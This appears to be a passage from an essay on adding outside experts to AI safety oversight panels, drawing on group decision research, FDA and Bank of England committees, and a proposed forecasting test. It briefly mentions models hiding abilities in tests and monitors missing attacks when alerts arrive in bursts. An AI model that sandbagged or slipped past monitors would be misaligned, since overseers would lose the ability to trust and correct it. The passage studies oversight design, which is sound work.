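An outsider's most useful knowledge is what her colleagues lack, and groups are bad at using such knowledge. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member had read all the evidence, about four in five groups chose him. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided his good points among the members. These groups still had the full evidence between them, but fewer than one in four chose him.

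A panel is more likely to discuss facts that all its members know, partly because more people can mention them. If each member of a nine-person panel independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact that all nine know will come up 96% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only the outsider knows. Social pressure also favors shared facts. Chan and Markou cite research in which people who mention what others already know make a better impression, because their listeners can confirm it. Explaining unfamiliar knowledge takes effort and invites doubt.

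Later experiments have repeated the result many times. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose members each held part of the evidence were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all of it. These experiments exaggerate the problem for a real panel, because the researchers arranged the facts so that each member's part of the evidence pointed to the wrong choice. On many safety cases the shared evidence will point to the right one. The danger is greatest when the shared evidence looks reassuring and one member knows why it is misleading, which is the situation that justifies hiring an outsider.

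It probably helps if members know one another's areas of expertise. In a 1995 experiment, Stasser and two colleagues found that groups discussed more of the facts that only one member knew when everyone had been told which member was the expert on which candidate. A chair could similarly ask the aviation specialist by name what she sees that the test results leave out, and have her write it down before the meeting. Chan and Markou found that FDA committees with more varied professions had wider discussions, which suggests that members do share some of their specialist knowledge.

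They also found wider discussions among members who had sat together more often. That weighs against Diane Vaughan's suggestion that NASA replace its outsiders every year. The FDA evidence suggests a drawback to short appointments, because temporary members follow others more and strangers say less. A single long term may be the better compromise, and it would remove the incentive to vote in ways that help a member get reappointed.

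### One outsider or several, and with what staff

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, the classic evidence that it is hard to dissent alone. A student judged which of three lines matched another in length, after several people secretly working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. Students went along with the error about 37% of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the right answer. The lines were easy to judge, so the students were yielding to pressure more than to superior knowledge. A recruit from outside machine learning faces the same pressure and also has a real reason to think that her colleagues know better.

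When a panel averages its members' judgments, there is no clear point at which it has enough outsiders. If nine insiders' errors correlate at 0.6, the effective number of judges is 1.55. Replacing one insider with an equally accurate outsider whose errors correlate at 0.2 with everyone else's raises it to 1.77. A second replacement raises it to 2.01 and a third to 2.29, so each adds slightly more than the one before. In a majority vote, one outsider among eight insiders affects the result only when the insiders split four to four.

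*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) concluded that panels should include likely dissenters "in sufficient numbers". It also found that panels with more biostatisticians agreed more. The statisticians may have cleared up real confusion about the evidence, or the doctors may have deferred to them on questions that were not purely statistical. Adding a second profession can reduce visible disagreement, and the vote count won't show whether this is an improvement.

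Even if an oversight body recruits several outsiders, their judgments may not be independent if everyone relies on the same staff. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee had this problem soon after it began work. The Bank's economists reported to the executives who sat on the committee as internal members. In 1999 the external members complained that they had too little research support to test what they were told, and the Bank agreed to give them their own economists. The resulting unit published their research, including the paper by Besley, Meads and Surico.

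The evidence that the unit made external members more independent is weak, because nobody seems to have compared their votes before and after it opened. The unit also didn't change who controlled the official forecast, and David Blanchflower complained about the governor's control of it years after the unit opened. Members could use the unit to question an assumption, but the committee still started from the Bank's numbers.

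The equivalent for an AI panel would be an engineer who works for the outsiders and can rerun a developer's tests. An accident investigator who suspects that a monitor fails when alerts arrive in bursts could then have the engineer check, instead of asking the people who built the test. The engineer, trained as an insider, would share insiders' blind spots about how to run the test, but the outsider would choose what to test. The engineer could belong to a separate professional unit, as the Federal Trade Commission's economists did.

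### Who should answer which question

A panel can either let an outsider decide a question alone or combine her judgment with the insiders' judgments on the same question. The better choice depends on how much more accurate she is than the insiders.

On the panel that estimates how long a developer would take to shut down a misbehaving system, each insider has a typical error of 10 hours, and the average of nine insiders' estimates has a typical error of 8 hours. Suppose that the outsider has run emergency control rooms for 20 years, and that her errors correlate at 0.2 with each insider's. The chair can use the outsider's estimate alone or take the midpoint between it and the insiders' average. If her typical error is 7 hours, the midpoint is better, with an error of about 5.9 hours. If her typical error is 3 hours, the midpoint has an error of about 4.6 hours, so including the insiders'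 estimates makes the answer worse. The two methods are equally accurate when her typical error is about 5.3 hours, roughly half of an individual insider's.

By that standard, outsiders should decide few questions alone. A virologist could reasonably decide whether a laboratory protocol would work, and a control-room specialist could decide whether a rota leaves anyone awake to read alerts, because their fields have long experience with these questions and get fairly quick feedback. For the same reason, insiders should have the main say on whether a model hides its abilities in tests, although they have less experience to draw on. Everyone should share the decision on whether to release the system, because no profession has shown that it is twice as accurate as another at judging this.

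A specialist who decides alone has nobody to catch her mistakes. The panel can reduce that risk with little extra work by having the insiders write down an estimate too, and asking for an explanation only when the estimates differ widely. Keeping some questions in common also helps in the longer term, because the institute can't find out how far a specialist's errors differ from anyone else's if every specialist answers only her own questions.

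Qinghua Lu's *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes that "diverse supervisors" assess an AI agent's actions during a test, before the system allows them. The supervisors may be AI systems, people or both. They can examine different concerns, or the same concern with different models, evidence or methods, and can work separately before comparing findings. The proposal is about controlling test runs, not hiring, and Lu does not report a trial of it. Lu also warns that different supervisors may rely on the same wrong information or overlook the same risk, so "agreement alone does not establish safety". That warning applies to any panel.

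Members of the FDA's advisory committees all read the same briefing papers, written by the agency and the drug company. Simultaneous voting can stop a cardiologist from copying a statistician, but both will be wrong if a side effect is missing from the data. An AI panel whose members all read the developer's safety case has the same weakness. Giving some of them a different source, such as interviews with the staff who answer the alerts or raw test logs, might lower the correlation between their errors more than changing the mix of professions again would.

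### What independence costs

Outsiders' salaries may be a smaller burden than the extra work for technical staff. If outsiders replace insiders, the remaining insiders have to do the technical work of those who left. If outsiders are hired in addition to insiders, each one needs some of an engineer's time, and AI institutes already struggle to recruit good engineers.

FDA committees mostly meet in public, and anyone can read the transcripts, but an AI panel will often have to discuss how a model breaks into computers or helps to make a weapon. Its members therefore need security clearance, which can take months. Until then, recruits can attend meetings but can't read the most important evidence. Clearance rules also tend to favour citizens and long-term residents, which shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Training takes more months, and if insiders provide all of it, recruits may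 lose some of the independence they were appointed for.

Decisions become slower too. Lu notes that diverse assessments take computation, human review effort and decision time, and recommends specifying in advance which requests need which assessments. Written estimates add at least one round of work to every judgment. The FDA limits the extra work by convening committees only for difficult cases. Urfalino and Costa note that critics counted meetings for just 24% of the 147 new drugs it considered between 2000 and 2006. An AI institute could similarly keep the full procedure for the few systems near a danger threshold. It shouldn't use the procedure at all in an emergency. Lu argues that a test which could affect real systems or people must stop without waiting for the supervisors to agree, and it shouldn't wait for a human panel to agree either.

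The hardest risk to plan for is that recruits will be confidently wrong. A specialist who has been right about pumps or aircraft for 20 years may be just as confident about AI, even where her experience misleads her. Her colleagues may hesitate to correct her because they were told that she would see what they can't. Procedures that shield her from their influence also make her mistakes harder to correct. Under a supermajority rule, a few outsiders who share a misunderstanding could block a safe system indefinitely. An institute can limit this danger by teaching recruits the technology before they vote and by letting them revise their judgments after discussion, though both measures bring their views closer to the insiders'. It also needs to check how accurate the recruits' judgments are.

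### A test that an AI institute could run

Institutes that test AI systems regularly produce results that nobody knows in advance, so their staff could predict the outcome before each test. Suitable questions, such as how many of 100 hacking tasks a new model will complete, what share of staged attacks a monitor will catch, or how many hours a developer will take to respond to a report of a flaw, have numerical answers. Several insiders and several outsiders would write their predictions alone and seal them.

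When the result arrived, the institute would subtract it from each prediction to get that person's error. It would convert the errors to a common scale, so that a question measured in thousands of hours didn't dominate the rest, and record each person's bias and the variance of their errors. Finally, it would calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair of insiders and of each insider and outsider. If the correlations were about 0.6 among insiders and about 0.2 between insiders and outsiders, the assumptions in the nine-member example would be right.

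The number of predictions needed follows from a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised. He converted a correlation r into a quantity, z, whose sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of cases:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

With n cases, z has a variance of about 1/(n − 3). A correlation of 0.6 gives a z of 0.693 and a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.203, so the gap is 0.490. If the two correlations come from separate samples of n cases, the gap has a standard error of √[2/(n − 3)]. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which requires the gap to be about 2.8 standard errors wide. Therefore:

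n = 3 + 2 × (2.80/0.490)² ≈ 68.3

The institute would need 69 cases, or about 70. The number rises steeply if outsiders differ less from insiders than the example assumes.

| Correlation between two insiders | Correlation between an insider and an outsider | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 69 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 762 |

The two correlations would not come from separate samples, because both would be based on the same people's predictions of the same results. For one outsider and two insiders, a standard correction for this overlap reduces 69 to about 60, so the simpler calculation is conservative.

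Other problems increase the number of cases needed. Some results depend partly on luck, which shifts everyone's errors in the same direction. If luck added as much variance as each person's own errors, the measured correlations would be 0.8 and 0.6 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, and the test would need 99 cases. Averaging each result over many runs of the model would reduce the luck. More seriously, 70 predictions about one model are not 70 separate cases, because if the model is much better than anyone expected, everyone will be too low on all of them. The cases should come from many models and several developers, and collecting them could take a small institute more than a year. Fisher's method also assumes that errors roughly follow a bell curve, so a few enormous misses could distort the result.

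Even 70 good cases would give only a rough answer. If the measured correlation between insiders and outsiders were 0.2, the true figure could plausibly be from −0.04 to 0.42. With the example's other figures unchanged, a panel of six insiders and three outsiders would be worth between 1.8 and 3.2 independent judges, compared with 1.55 for nine insiders. That would be enough to conclude that the outsiders helped, but not to tell whether they were worth their cost. Three outsiders also would not represent their professions, since another aviation specialist might think more like an insider.

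The institute should reward recruits for accuracy and never for disagreeing with others, since recruits who knew that managers wanted low correlations between predictions could produce them by guessing wildly. It could also measure deference directly by having everyone predict again after seeing the others' answers. A good record in this exercise would not qualify anyone to judge the risk of catastrophe, as the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament suggested.

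At an hour per prediction, 70 cases would take each person about two working weeks. Repeating the exercise two years later would show whether the outsiders had come to share the insiders' errors only if the change were large. Seventy cases each time could reveal a rise in the correlation between the two groups' errors from 0.2 to 0.6, but detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 would take about 325 cases each time. A small institute could therefore lose half of the difference it recruited outsiders for without detecting the loss.
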